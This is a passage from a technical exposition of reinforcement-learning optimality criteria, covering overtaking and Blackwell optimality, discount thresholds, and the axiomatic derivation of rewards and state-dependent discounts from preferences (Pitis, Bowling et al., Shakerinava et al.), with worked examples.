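The lead of u over v in total reward is 2 − c after an odd number of steps and −c after an even number. If c is strictly between 0 and 2, the lead keeps changing sign, so the overtaking criterion cannot compare the streams. The lead averages 1 − c over time, so average overtaking ranks u higher if c is below 1 and v higher if c is above 1. With discount factor γ, u is worth 2/(1 + γ) − c more than v, which also approaches 1 − c as γ approaches 1.

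| Criterion | Prefers u | Prefers v | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Never | Never | Indifferent for every c |
| Overtaking | c ≤ 0 | c ≥ 2 | Cannot compare |
| Average overtaking, 1-optimality | c < 1 | c > 1 | Indifferent at c = 1 |
| Blackwell optimality | c ≤ 1 | c > 1 | – |

The average reward of u equals that of the alternative even if c is a million. Blackwell optimality differs from 1-optimality only at c = 1, where the advantage of u, 2/(1 + γ) − 1, is positive for every γ below 1 but tends to 0 as γ approaches 1.

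Gaps in the overtaking criterion are a problem for representing it by a utility function. Let c = 1, and improve u slightly to u′ = (2.5, 0, 2, 0, …). The criterion ranks u′ above u but cannot compare either with v. This violates negative transitivity, which a utility representation requires. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) uses a very similar rule in place of horizon continuity. The rule ranks one policy at least as high as another if its expected cumulative reward is at least as high at every horizon from some point on. Without discounting, this rule also leaves u and v unranked when c is strictly between 0 and 2.

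The name "bias optimality" comes from the way values grow as γ approaches 1. For a stationary policy with gain g,

V(s) = g(s)/(1 − γ) + h(s) + (terms that go to 0),

and h is called the bias. For the repair policy, h is 10/3 in Good and −20/3 in Worn, so in the long run, starting with a Good machine is worth 10 more in total. Among stationary policies, 1-optimality compares gains first and uses the bias only to break ties. It therefore prefers repairing a Worn machine at once, since every step of delay earns 4 instead of the long-run average of 5, a permanent loss of 1.

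This order of priority conflicts with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Consider three plans for a Worn machine:

- Always repair it, which has a gain of 5.
- Repair it once and never again, which has a gain of 4. The repair costs 5, and the machine then earns 10 per step for two steps on average. That gives 15 over three steps, instead of the 12 from running it Worn, for an advantage of 3.
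- Never repair it, which also has a gain of 4 but without the extra 3.

1-optimality ranks the plans in this order. Continuity requires some lottery between the first and third plans to be worse than the second. But a lottery with even a one-in-a-million chance of the first plan has a gain slightly above 4, so it is better than the second plan. No real-valued utility function can therefore represent this ranking by expected utility. Plain average reward avoids the conflict because it ranks the second and third plans as equally good.

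### Jonsson's axioms

Average overtaking might seem an arbitrary compromise between a criterion that ignores too much and one that leaves too many comparisons open. Jonsson shows that it follows from weaker requirements. Let ≿ be a transitive preference over bounded reward streams, which may leave some pairs unranked. The axioms are:

- *A1, monotonicity.* If u is at least as high as v at every step and higher at some step, then u ≻ v.
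- *A2, no discounting.* Swapping the rewards at two steps makes no difference.
- *A3, consistency.* Suppose we replace all rewards after step n by 0 in both streams. If u is then strictly better for every sufficiently large n, then u ≿ v.
- *A4, stationarity.* Placing the same reward in front of both streams does not change how they rank.
- *A5, invariance.* Adding the same stream to both sides preserves u ≿ v.

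A4 is Koopmans's stationarity. Ordinary discounting violates A2. Average reward violates A1, since it gives (1, 0, 0, …) the same value as a stream of zeros, but it satisfies the other four. It satisfies A3 only trivially, because all streams that end in zeros have the same average reward.

Jonsson's Theorem 1 states that if ≿ satisfies A1 to A5, a policy that is optimal under ≿ among stationary policies is also average-overtaking optimal among them. The main case is when u and v come from stationary policies with the same long-run average. Let D = (D₁, D₂, …) be the sequence of leads. We can prove that if u ≿ v, then D has a non-negative average:

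1. Each difference u_t − v_t is the change in the lead from one step to the next, so u − v = D − (0, D), where (0, D) is D delayed by one step. By A5, u ≿ v exactly when D ≿ (0, D).
2. By A4, we can put another 0 in front of both sides, which gives (0, D) ≿ (0, 0, D), and so on. By transitivity, D is at least as good as D delayed by n steps, for every n.
3. Suppose the average of D were negative. Up to any step T ≥ n, the total of D minus the total of its delayed copy is the sum of the last n entries of D. Since D settles into a repeating pattern, this sum is below −1 for every such T if n is large enough.
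4. For streams that end in zeros, A1, A2 and A5 imply that only the total matters, and that more is better. The delayed copy therefore beats D at every cut-off T ≥ n, even if we first add 1 to D. By A3 it is at least as good as this improved D, and by A1 it is strictly better than D itself, which contradicts step 2.

If the two streams have different averages, the axioms already require a preference for the higher one.

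The converse of the theorem is false, because the overtaking criterion satisfies all five axioms but does not rank u and v in the example. The axioms therefore imply that any policy optimal under ≿ is average-overtaking optimal, but they do not guarantee that one exists.

Jonsson adds a *compensation principle*, which requires that an initial reward equal to a stream's average exactly offset delaying the stream by one step. In the example, v is u delayed by one step, with an initial reward of c. The average of u is 1, so the agent should be indifferent between u and v when c = 1. Together with A1 and A5, this principle completely characterises average overtaking on the streams that stationary policies generate.

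### Blackwell optimality

Every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. In the proof that Grand-Clément and Petrik set out, the value of such a policy solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients contain γ. The value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between two policies' values. This difference is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. Because there are finitely many policies and states, there is a last point at which any difference that isn't zero everywhere equals zero. Beyond that point, the order of any two policies' values in each state stays the same, so a policy that is optimal there remains optimal as γ approaches 1.

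Discount factors from 0 to 1 thus divide into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal stationary policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes. The machine has two intervals, which meet at 6/7, and the repair policy is Blackwell optimal.

A Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises average reward. Multiplying a discounted value by 1 − γ turns it into an average of rewards with weights (1 − γ)γ^t, which sum to 1. If a policy has a gain, this average approaches the gain as γ goes to 1. A policy that is at least as good as another for every γ near 1 therefore has at least as high a gain. The argument also applies to comparisons with policies that use the whole history, and the process does not need to be unichain.

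*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Blackwell optimality for tasks in which a program should reach a correct answer in few steps. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time after 100 steps and another succeeds 80% of the time after 10. Any discount factor below about 0.9987 favours the shorter, less reliable policy. Under Blackwell optimality, the more reliable policy is better, and length matters only among policies with the highest success rate.

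### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as a threshold above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. If we knew this threshold, we could find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving a single discounted problem with a discount factor above it. For the machine, the threshold is 6/7.

No threshold below 1 works for all processes, even very small ones. In Jonsson's example with c = 1.01, the second action is Blackwell optimal but is better only for γ above 2/1.01 − 1, or about 0.980. With c = 1.0001, the threshold is 0.9998. A general bound must therefore account for how finely the rewards can differ, and it must also do so for the transition probabilities.

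Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, give the strongest bounds so far. Their results cover two-player games in which the players take turns, with MDPs as the one-player case. Suppose there are n states, the rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and the transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator M. Write ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is close to 1 − γ when γ is near 1. Every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal if

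ρ < 1 / (4 · W · M^(n−1) · B),

where B is the largest binomial coefficient of n + 1, that is, the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounding down. For the machine, n = 2, W = 10, M = 2 and B = 3, so the bound on ρ is 1/240 and any γ above 0.996 is safe. The true threshold of 6/7 corresponds to ρ = 1/6, so the guarantee is cautious here.

The bound improves on earlier ones because its proof compares only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because any policy that is not optimal for a given γ can be improved by changing its action in one state. The polynomials that describe these comparisons have lower degrees and smaller coefficients than those for arbitrary pairs of policies, which keeps their roots further from the limit.

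Allamigeon and colleagues also construct a process to show why the threshold can be so extreme. At each step, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or take a reward of 2W − 1. Taking the reward starts a chain of n − 1 transitions, each with probability 1/M. If all of them occur, the agent loses 1 per step forever. The agent refuses the reward only if it is patient enough that ρ is below roughly 1/((2W − 1)M^(n−1)). With ten states, W = 10 and M = 2, this process requires a γ within about 1/9,700 of 1, while the general guarantee requires one within about 1/9,500,000. The two bounds grow with M at the same rate, and the gap between them comes mainly from the factor B.

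If transitions are deterministic, the threshold can be much further from 1. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, showed that for rewards of bounded size, the logarithm of 1/(1 − γ) needs to grow only about as fast as √n · log n, rather than in proportion to n. The 2026 paper gives examples where this logarithm must grow at least as fast as the cube root of n · log n. It also corrects a method in the 2025 paper, which relied on a published theorem about polynomial roots that omits a necessary condition.

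Both papers study *d-sensitive optimality*, a sequence of criteria that compare policies first by gain (d = −1), then by bias (d = 0), then by further terms in the expansion of the value. With n states, a policy that is optimal up to d = n − 2 is Blackwell optimal. Maximising the gain alone is easier. For deterministic transitions, 1/(1 − γ) need only be of order W · n³ to guarantee the highest gain.

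Value iteration slows down as γ approaches 1, so the guaranteed threshold can make it impractically slow when transitions are random. The running time of linear programming depends on the number of digits in γ rather than on 1/(1 − γ), so a bound of this kind can still give the polynomial-time algorithms for MDPs that Grand-Clément and Petrik describe.

### Comparisons instead of rewards

Occupancy measures also make it possible to replace the reward function with pairwise comparisons. In a *Markov decision contest*, which Colaço Carr and colleagues introduce, a margin M(z, z′) states how strongly the user prefers one state-action pair z to another, z′, with M(z, z′) = −M(z′, z). To compare two policies, draw one pair from the occupancy measure of each and take the expected margin:

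Σ x(z) x′(z′) M(z, z′), summed over all z and z′.

A policy is optimal if this sum is at least 0 against every other policy whose long-run frequencies exist. If M(z, z′) = R(z) − R(z′), the sum is the difference between the two policies' gains, so average-reward MDPs are a special case. As with the gain, a finite past does not affect the comparison.

Suppose there is a single state with three actions, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each by a margin of 1. Each deterministic stationary policy loses to another. Taking each action a third of the time gives an expected margin of 0 against any rival, so it is optimal. Taking the first action half the time and the others a quarter of the time each loses by an expected margin of 1/4 to always taking the third. Optimal policies may therefore have to be randomized, unlike in an ordinary average-reward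 MDP.

For unichain contests, Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some stationary randomized policy is optimal among all the history-dependent policies they consider. The possible occupancy measures form a closed convex set, and comparing policies is a symmetric game in which two players each pick a point from that set. By the minimax theorem, some point x never loses on average. Choosing each action a in state s with probability proportional to x(s, a) gives the stationary policy.

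The optimal policy can also be found in polynomial time. A standard linear program for the game would have one variable for every stationary deterministic policy, or over a million variables with ten states and four actions. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead use the balance equations to write a program with |S||A| + |S| + 1 variables and 2|S||A| + |S| + 1 constraints, or 51 and 91 in the same example.

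For larger problems they propose an iterative algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration, which repeatedly raises the probability of actions that do well against the current policy. If the process also has no fixed cycles, the largest margin by which any other policy can beat the resulting policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K iterations. A neural-network version learned clearly faster than an earlier method for pairwise preferences on eight of 13 simulated robot-control tasks and clearly slower on one. It was faster on both tasks with cyclic preferences. In one of these, a walking robot's height beats speed, speed beats stability and stability beats height, so the optimal policy spends a third of its time on each.

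## Which rewards and discounts stationary preferences allow

So far, we started from the rewards in each criterion and checked whether the resulting preferences were stationary. We can also start from the preferences. Pitis shows that if an agent's preferences are stationary and satisfy the axioms of expected utility and dynamic consistency, they come from rewards and discounts. However, the discount can vary with the state and action, and it can exceed 1.

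### A Bellman equation from preferences

Pitis's Theorem 3 states that there are a function R and a positive function Γ such that, for every state s, action a and policy Π,

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)],

where U is the agent's utility for prospects and the next state s′ comes from T(s, a). This is the Bellman equation with Γ(s, a) in place of γ. The proof compares the agent's preferences just before and just after an action:

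1. Fix s and a, and vary only the policy Π that follows. Before the action, the agent scores Π by U(s, aΠ). After the action, but before it sees the next state, it scores Π by E[U(s′, Π)].
2. By dynamic consistency, the two scores put policies in the same order.
3. Tossing a coin between two policies produces the same random future as some single randomized policy. The two scores therefore also agree on lotteries over policies.
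4. Two utility functions that represent the same ranking of lotteries differ only by an added constant and a positive factor. Call the constant R(s, a) and the factor Γ(s, a).

The proof needs step 3 because agreement on single policies does not guarantee agreement on lotteries over them. In the traveller example, squaring the utilities kept the three places in the same order but changed a choice between lotteries.

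Stationary preferences enter the proof through U, which takes only a state and a policy as inputs. If the agent's ranking in s depended on how it got there, R and Γ would have to depend on the history too. Applying the equation repeatedly gives a sum in which the product of all earlier discounts multiplies each reward:

R(s₀, a₀) + Γ(s₀, a₀)R(s₁, a₁) + Γ(s₀, a₀)Γ(s₁, a₁)R(s₂, a₂) + ….

### The Cliff Example

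Pitis uses an example to show that a fixed discount can be too restrictive. An agent walks along a cliff forever in one direction, on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Its utilities are as follows.

| Starting path | Plan | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Stay forever | 100 |
| Middle | Stay forever | 0 |
| Middle | Jump down at once | 80 |
| Middle | Stay for one step, then jump down | 70 |
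| High | Stay forever | 50 |
| High | Jump down twice in a row | 70 |
| High | Stay for one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

The best plan is always to get down to the low path as fast as possible. Suppose we try to represent these utilities with γ = 0.9. The Bellman equation determines the reward for each action:

- Staying on the low path: 100 − 0.9 · 100 = 10.
- Jumping from the middle to the low path: 80 − 0.9 · 100 = −10.
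- Jumping from the high to the middle path: 70 − 0.9 · 80 = −2.
- Staying on the middle path: 70 − 0.9 · 80 = −2.
- Staying on the high path: 60 − 0.9 · 70 = −3.

Staying on the middle path forever is then worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, and staying on the high path forever is worth −30. The true utilities are 0 and 50, so both values are wrong and their order is reversed.

Changing the discount factor γ does not make the high path worth more than the middle one. The reward for staying is 70 − 80γ per step on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path, a difference of 10(1 − γ). Discounted over an infinite future, this difference adds up to 10, so the middle path is worth 10 more than the high path for every fixed γ.

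We can see why by calculating the loss from waiting. If leaving a path now is worth x and staying forever is worth y, then waiting one step before leaving lowers the value by (1 − Γ)(x − y), where Γ is the discount for staying. In the example, waiting lowers the value by 10 on both paths. On the middle path, 10 = (1 − Γ)(80 − 0), so Γ = 0.875. On the high path, 10 = (1 − Γ)(70 − 50), so Γ = 0.5, which means no single discount factor fits both paths.

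The last two columns of the table show Pitis's solution, which fits all the utilities.

| Action | Reward if γ = 0.9 | Fitted reward R | Fitted discount Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on middle | −2 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay high | −3 | 25 | 0.5 |

The utilities determine only the rows for staying on the middle and high paths. Other values would also work in the remaining rows. For example, there is only one way to continue from the low path, so any discount below 1 fits there if we adjust the reward.

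These preferences satisfy all seven of Pitis's axioms, including horizon continuity. As the agent postpones its descent from the high path, the utility falls from 70 to 60, then 55, then 52.5, and approaches 50. On the middle path, the utility falls from 80 to 70, then 61.25, then 53.6, and approaches 0.

A discount below 1 can also represent a chance that the process ends, as with fixed discounting. The agent acts as if its walk ended with probability 1/2 after each step that stays on the high path, and with probability 1/8 after each step that stays on the middle path.

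When discounts vary, adding the same constant to every reward can change the agent's preferences. If we add 10 to each fitted reward, staying on the high path has utility 35/0.5 = 70 and staying on the middle path has utility 10/0.125 = 80, so the agent now prefers the middle path. The constant adds more utility where the discount is closer to 1. To add k to every utility, which preserves the ranking, we have to add k(1 − Γ(s, a)) to each reward.

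Economists also use variable discounts in models of asset prices, savings and monetary policy, as *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) describes. In one model, the discount moves randomly between three levels, which helps reproduce the observed distribution of wealth. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lets the discount depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. The standard results about optimal policies still hold if every discount is at most some number b below 1.

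### Discounts above 1

Individual discounts can exceed 1 if the agent cannot keep collecting them forever. Pitis changes the Cliff Example so that an agent trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time, and raises the discount for this action from 0.5 to 1.2. Suppose the agent always tries to stay high and jumps to the low path as soon as it slips. Its utility X satisfies

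X = 25 + 1.2 · (0.5X + 0.5 · 80),

so X = 182.5. If the agent never slipped, its rewards would be 25, then 1.2 · 25, then 1.44 · 25 and so on, with an infinite total. But the chance of never slipping is 0. Each further step on the high path multiplies the future by 1.2 and has probability 0.5, so on average its weight shrinks by a factor of 0.6.

Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had earlier derived a similar equation but concluded that discounts can never exceed 1. They assumed that every trajectory has a utility, including one that repeats the same state and action forever, and that these utilities are bounded. If the repeated step has a discount Γ above 1, its reward must be 0, since otherwise the total would diverge. Placing that step n times in front of a trajectory with non-zero utility then multiplies the utility by Γⁿ, which eventually exceeds any bound.

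Pitis replies that an agent need not have preferences about impossible trajectories. A chess player cannot open with the same pawn move forever, so there is no reason to ask how good that would be. This reply is convincing if preferences concern a particular process, but less so if they are supposed to apply to any process the agent might face, since in some processes the step could repeat forever.

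The important quantity is the product of the discounts over time. Pitis's Theorem 4 shows that, with finitely many states, horizon continuity makes the expected product go to 0 under every stationary policy if the utilities of different policies vary enough across states. Economists have a similar condition. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), Stachurski and Zhang proved that the usual dynamic programming methods work if the discount is below 1 on average in the long run.

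### The optimizing MDP

Although a fixed discount factor cannot always represent the agent's preferences, it can always reproduce its best behaviour. Suppose the agent has an optimal stationary policy. Let U*(s) be the utility of following it from s, and U*(s, a) the utility of taking action a first and following it afterwards. Choose any γ below 1 and define the reward as

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)].

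Then R(s, a) + γE[U*(s′)] equals U*(s, a), and the largest of these over all actions is U*(s). U* therefore solves the Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution, so the optimal values in this MDP are the agent's true utilities. By Pitis's Theorem 6, exactly one reward function for each γ achieves this match for every state and action. He calls the resulting MDP the *optimizing MDP*.

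The rewards computed above for γ = 0.9 are those of the optimizing MDP for the Cliff Example. They give the correct values to plans with one mistake at the first step and optimal actions afterwards, such as 60 for waiting one step on the high path. Waiting two steps has a value of 51 in the MDP but a true value of 55, and waiting forever has a value of −30 in the MDP but a true value of 50. The errors accumulate because each further step uses a discount of 0.9 instead of the agent's own discount of 0.5.

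Pitis's Theorem 7 gives the exact size of the error. For a policy that stays in one state, it reduces to

U = V + ((γ − Γ)/(1 − Γ)) · (V* − V),

where V is the policy's value in the optimizing MDP and V* is the optimal value. Staying high and staying on the middle path both fall 100 short of the optimal value in the MDP. But the correction is 0.8 · 100 = 80 for the high path and only 0.2 · 100 = 20 for the middle one, which restores the true utilities of 50 and 0.

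Although the two paths start from different states, an agent on the high path can choose between staying there forever and jumping to the middle path and staying there. Under the fitted rewards and discounts, staying on the high path is worth 50 and jumping is worth −2. In the optimizing MDP, staying is worth −30 and jumping is worth −20, so an agent that had not yet discovered the low path would jump when it should stay. The optimizing MDP is therefore safe only for an agent that can find the optimal policy.

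The theorem also implies that if an agent satisfies the axioms and acts optimally, then for every γ, some reward function explains its actions. An observer therefore cannot tell from its actions alone whether its discount is fixed. To find out, the observer would need to know how the agent ranks plans it does not choose.

### Memorylessness, additivity and path-obliviousness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive a similar equation from lotteries over finite trajectories instead of prospects. Besides the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they need only memorylessness, under which a shared past never changes a ranking. Let t be a transition, made up of a state, an action and the next state, and let τ be a trajectory that follows it. The utility then has the form

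u(t · τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where r(t) is a reward, m(t) is a positive multiplier, and the empty trajectory has utility 0. The proof again uses the uniqueness of utilities, since placing t in front of every continuation preserves their order. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call an MDP with these multipliers an *affine-reward MDP*.

The multiplier can lead to surprising rankings of whole trajectories. In the paper's example, an agent reaches s₂ through s₁ or ŝ₁ and then goes to s₃ or ŝ₃. Suppose the route through ŝ₁ has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1, and the route through s₁ has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. From s₂, going to ŝ₃ is worth 10 and going to s₃ is worth 5. Taken separately, ŝ₁ is better than s₁ and ŝ₃ is better than s₃. But the trajectory through ŝ₁ and ŝ₃ is worth 2 + 0.1 · 10 = 3, which is less than the 1 + 5 = 6 from the trajectory through s₁ and s₃.

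A stronger axiom, *additivity*, rules this out. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two pasts that end in the same state, let L and M be lotteries over continuations, and let N and K be any other lotteries. The axiom states that, for every probability p,

p(τ₁ · L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁ · M) + (1 − p)K

exactly when the same is true with τ₂ in place of τ₁. Memorylessness is the special case in which N and K are the same and one of the pasts is empty.

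Additivity makes every multiplier equal to 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. To see this, compare two descriptions of the same coin toss. In both, the agent either follows τ or stops at once, but the first lists τ as heads and the second lists it as tails. The agent must be indifferent between them. By additivity, it is still indifferent if we put t before the heads outcome in both. In utilities, this means that

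½(r(t) + m(t)u(τ)) + ½ · 0 = ½r(t) + ½u(τ),

so m(t) = 1 unless every continuation has utility 0, in which case the multiplier makes no difference.

A fixed discount factor is compatible with this result if we model the discount as a constant chance, at each step, that the process ends. Otherwise, discounting violates additivity, because the value of a good outcome depends on whether it comes before or after an extra step.

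The strongest of the three axioms is *path-obliviousness*, which requires that only a trajectory's initial and final states matter. If the agent can reach every state from some state s₀, the utility of a trajectory from s to s′ is then φ(s′) − φ(s) for some function φ, called a potential. To construct φ, we choose a value for φ(s₀). For every other state s, φ(s) is that value plus the utility of any route from s₀ to s, since all such routes have the same utility.

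This suits a chess player who cares only about winning, but not a gymnast, whose score depends on the whole performance. It also does not suit the machine owner, because every trajectory that returns to its starting state has utility 0. A machine that stayed Good would earn nothing, however much it produced.

Memorylessness allows the multiplier to depend on the next state, whereas the multiplier in Pitis's similar equation, Γ(s, a), depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. Policy 1 is worth 10 in A and 0 in B, and policy 2 is worth 0 in A and 5 in B. After the action, policy 1 has the higher expected utility, 5 against 2.5. But if the transition to A has a multiplier of 1 and the transition to B a multiplier of 3, then before the action policy 2 is better, by 7.5 to 5. This reversal violates Pitis's dynamic consistency but not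 memorylessness, which applies only to comparisons of continuations made once the next state is known.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single numerical reward. Whether this is true depends on what we count as a goal. If the goal is only to follow a given stationary deterministic policy, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that we can always use a reward of +1 for the action the policy chooses and −1 for any other, though this gives little information about which mistakes are worse.

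Bowling and colleagues therefore define a goal as a ranking of lotteries over finite histories of observations and actions. If the reward may depend on the entire history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to guarantee a reward that represents this ranking. The reward for a step is the amount by which it changes the utility of the history, but calculating it can require remembering the whole history.

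A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest step. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that the range of goals it can express is only one consideration. Markov rewards also work with dynamic programming, and therefore with many existing planning and learning algorithms.

To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called *temporal γ-indifference*. For every step t and all lotteries A and B, the agent must be indifferent between

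- t · A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise, and
- t · B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and A otherwise.

In terms of utility, this means that putting t in front of both options multiplies the difference between them by γ(t), so u(t · A) − u(t · B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)). For example, suppose A is worth 12, B is worth 3, and t has a reward of 1 and a discount of 1/2. Then t · A is worth 7 and t · B is worth 2.5. The first lottery is worth (2/3) · 7 + (1/3) · 3 = 17/3, and the second is worth (2/3) · 2.5 + (1/3) · 12 = 17/3.

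If B is the empty history, with utility 0, the equation becomes u(t · A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), where r(t) is the utility of t alone. This is the main step in proving the Markov Reward Theorem, which states that a ranking satisfies the five axioms if and only if it has a Markov reward and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each step.

The new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, contains the discount function from the start and almost restates the equation it is supposed to justify, whereas memorylessness only requires that an order stay the same, and the multiplier follows from the proof. But temporal γ-indifference makes it possible to state exactly what an MDP with a fixed discount assumes, namely that every step shrinks differences in utility by the same factor.

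The table compares the axioms. Each is in addition to the axioms of expected utility.

| Additional axiom | Utility | Discount or multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency, for stationary preferences over prospects | R(s, a) + Γ(s, a)E[U(s′, Π)] | Positive, depends on state and action |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(τ) | Positive, depends on the transition |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(τ) | From 0 to 1, depends on the step |
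| Temporal γ-indifference with one γ | r(t) + γu(τ) | The same for every step |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(τ) | 1 |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(s′) − φ(s) | 1 |

Bowling and colleagues prove that additivity is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with γ(t) = 1. Memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference if γ(t) can be any positive number. They state that this also holds if γ(t) can be 0, but their proof assumes a positive γ(t). If γ(t) = 0, the agent is indifferent between all continuations after t, even if it was not indifferent before, which violates memorylessness.

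The theorem can be applied to two goals that no Markov reward can express. In one, a designer accepts only a policy that takes a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. Other policies produce the same histories, so a ranking of histories cannot express this goal. In the other, a designer wants the agent to take different actions in two successive states, without caring which comes first. The best action in the second state then depends on what the agent did in the first, so the designer's preferences are not stationary.

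*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that the axioms exclude some goals of living things. Completeness requires the agent to compare any two outcomes, but evolution produces grass and grasshoppers without ranking one above the other. This is weak evidence against completeness for a single agent, since no single organism has to choose between the two. The paper's objection to independence is stronger. An animal may need to gather food while keeping its overall risk within a limit. Adding a safe option to a risky plan can bring the average risk below that limit and reverse a preference, which independence forbids.

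### Trajectories or prospects

Pitis and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh disagree about what the agent should rank. Using trajectories has several advantages:

- If there are countably many states and actions, there are only countably many finite trajectories. By contrast, there is a continuum of randomized policies even for one state with two actions.
- Memorylessness replaces Pitis's assumption of stationary preferences and two of his axioms.
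- Preferences over trajectories do not depend on the transition probabilities. If the machine owner learns that machines wear out faster than expected, every prospect changes, but the ranking of trajectories can stay the same.

Trajectories also make it easier to work out the rewards. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that compares lotteries over single steps and over the same step taken twice. If taking a step t once has utility 4 and taking it twice has utility 7, its reward is 4 and its discount is 0.75, because 7 = 4 + 0.75 · 4. By contrast, Pitis concedes that people have no obvious way to express preferences over abstract prospects.

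Prospects are useful because they are what an agent can actually bring about. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) defines them as the random processes that policies generate. Two policies that generate the same process therefore give the same prospect, so no axiom is needed to make an agent indifferent between them. Prospects also already cover infinite futures, whereas Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need their extra assumption that totals converge.

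Trajectories seem the better choice for a designer who has to specify a goal before knowing the environment, since the designer can compare them without knowing any transition probabilities. Using prospects makes it easier to judge whether an existing agent's choices are coherent in a known process, because the agent doesn't need preferences about futures that cannot occur. Both approaches need a further assumption to produce a fixed discount.

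### Rewards in order of priority

We can also drop continuity, the axiom of expected utility that rules out infinitely bad outcomes. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences can then be represented by a list of numbers in order of priority instead of a single utility. The agent compares two lists in *lexicographic* order, like words in a dictionary, looking at the second numbers only if the first are equal, and so on.

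Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend Hausner's theorem to sequences of events. With memorylessness, the utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is

u(e · τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where r(e) is now a vector and Γ(e) is a matrix. The matrix has positive entries on its diagonal and zeros above it. Lower priorities therefore cannot affect higher ones, but higher priorities can affect lower ones. Γ(e) can also be the zero matrix, which represents an event that ends the process. To allow for such events, Shakerinava and colleagues relax memorylessness so that an event can make the agent indifferent between everything that follows.

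The *Safety First* axiom describes a simple case in which one outcome is so unsafe that any positive chance of it is worse than every safe lottery. If continuity still applies to safe outcomes, two numbers are enough to represent utility: minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, and the probability of safety times the expected utility given safety. Suppose the future after an ordinary event has a 0.1 chance of being unsafe and an expected utility of 20 if safe, so that its utility is (−0.1, 18). If the event has a reward of 5 and a multiplier of 1, the reward is weighted by the 0.9 probability of safety, and the total is (−0.1, 0.9 · 5 + 18) = (−0.1, 22.5).

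Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite lexicographic MDP whose matrices have all diagonal entries below 1 has a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every state. The Safety First case does not meet this condition. Its first diagonal entry is 1, because a disaster counts as much later as it does now.

The conclusion still holds there if the second entry is always below 1. The first priority is an undiscounted problem in which no reward is above 0, so by Strauch's result, any policy that always chooses risk-minimising actions achieves the minimum risk. Among those actions, the second priority is an ordinary discounted problem, which has a stationary solution.

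This makes lexicographic goals easier to work with than limits on expected risk, which may require random actions and a different policy for each initial distribution. But under a strict priority, the agent must avoid a route with even a one-in-a-billion higher chance of disaster than another, however much better it is in other respects. When risks come from noisy estimates, exact ties are rare, so the second priority may hardly ever matter. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

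### Optimal policies without a reward function

An agent can have an optimal policy even when no reward represents its preferences. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) introduces the *Direct Preference Process*, which has observations, actions, a fixed number of steps and a ranking of lotteries over complete trajectories, but no reward function. The next observation may depend on the whole history.

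A complete and transitive ranking does not guarantee that some policy is optimal at every point. Suppose an agent initially wants to take a certain action as rarely as possible, but after one particular history wants to take it as often as possible. The best plan from the start avoids the action after that history, but the best plan from that history uses it, so no policy is optimal at both points.

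Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that adding *consistency* is enough to guarantee a deterministic policy that is optimal after every history that can occur. Consistency means that if B is at least as good as A, then mixing B with any lottery C is at least as good as mixing A with C in the same proportions. The proof works backwards from the last step. At each history, the agent chooses the best action, given optimal behaviour afterwards. Consistency ensures that improving the continuation after each possible observation cannot make the overall lottery worse.

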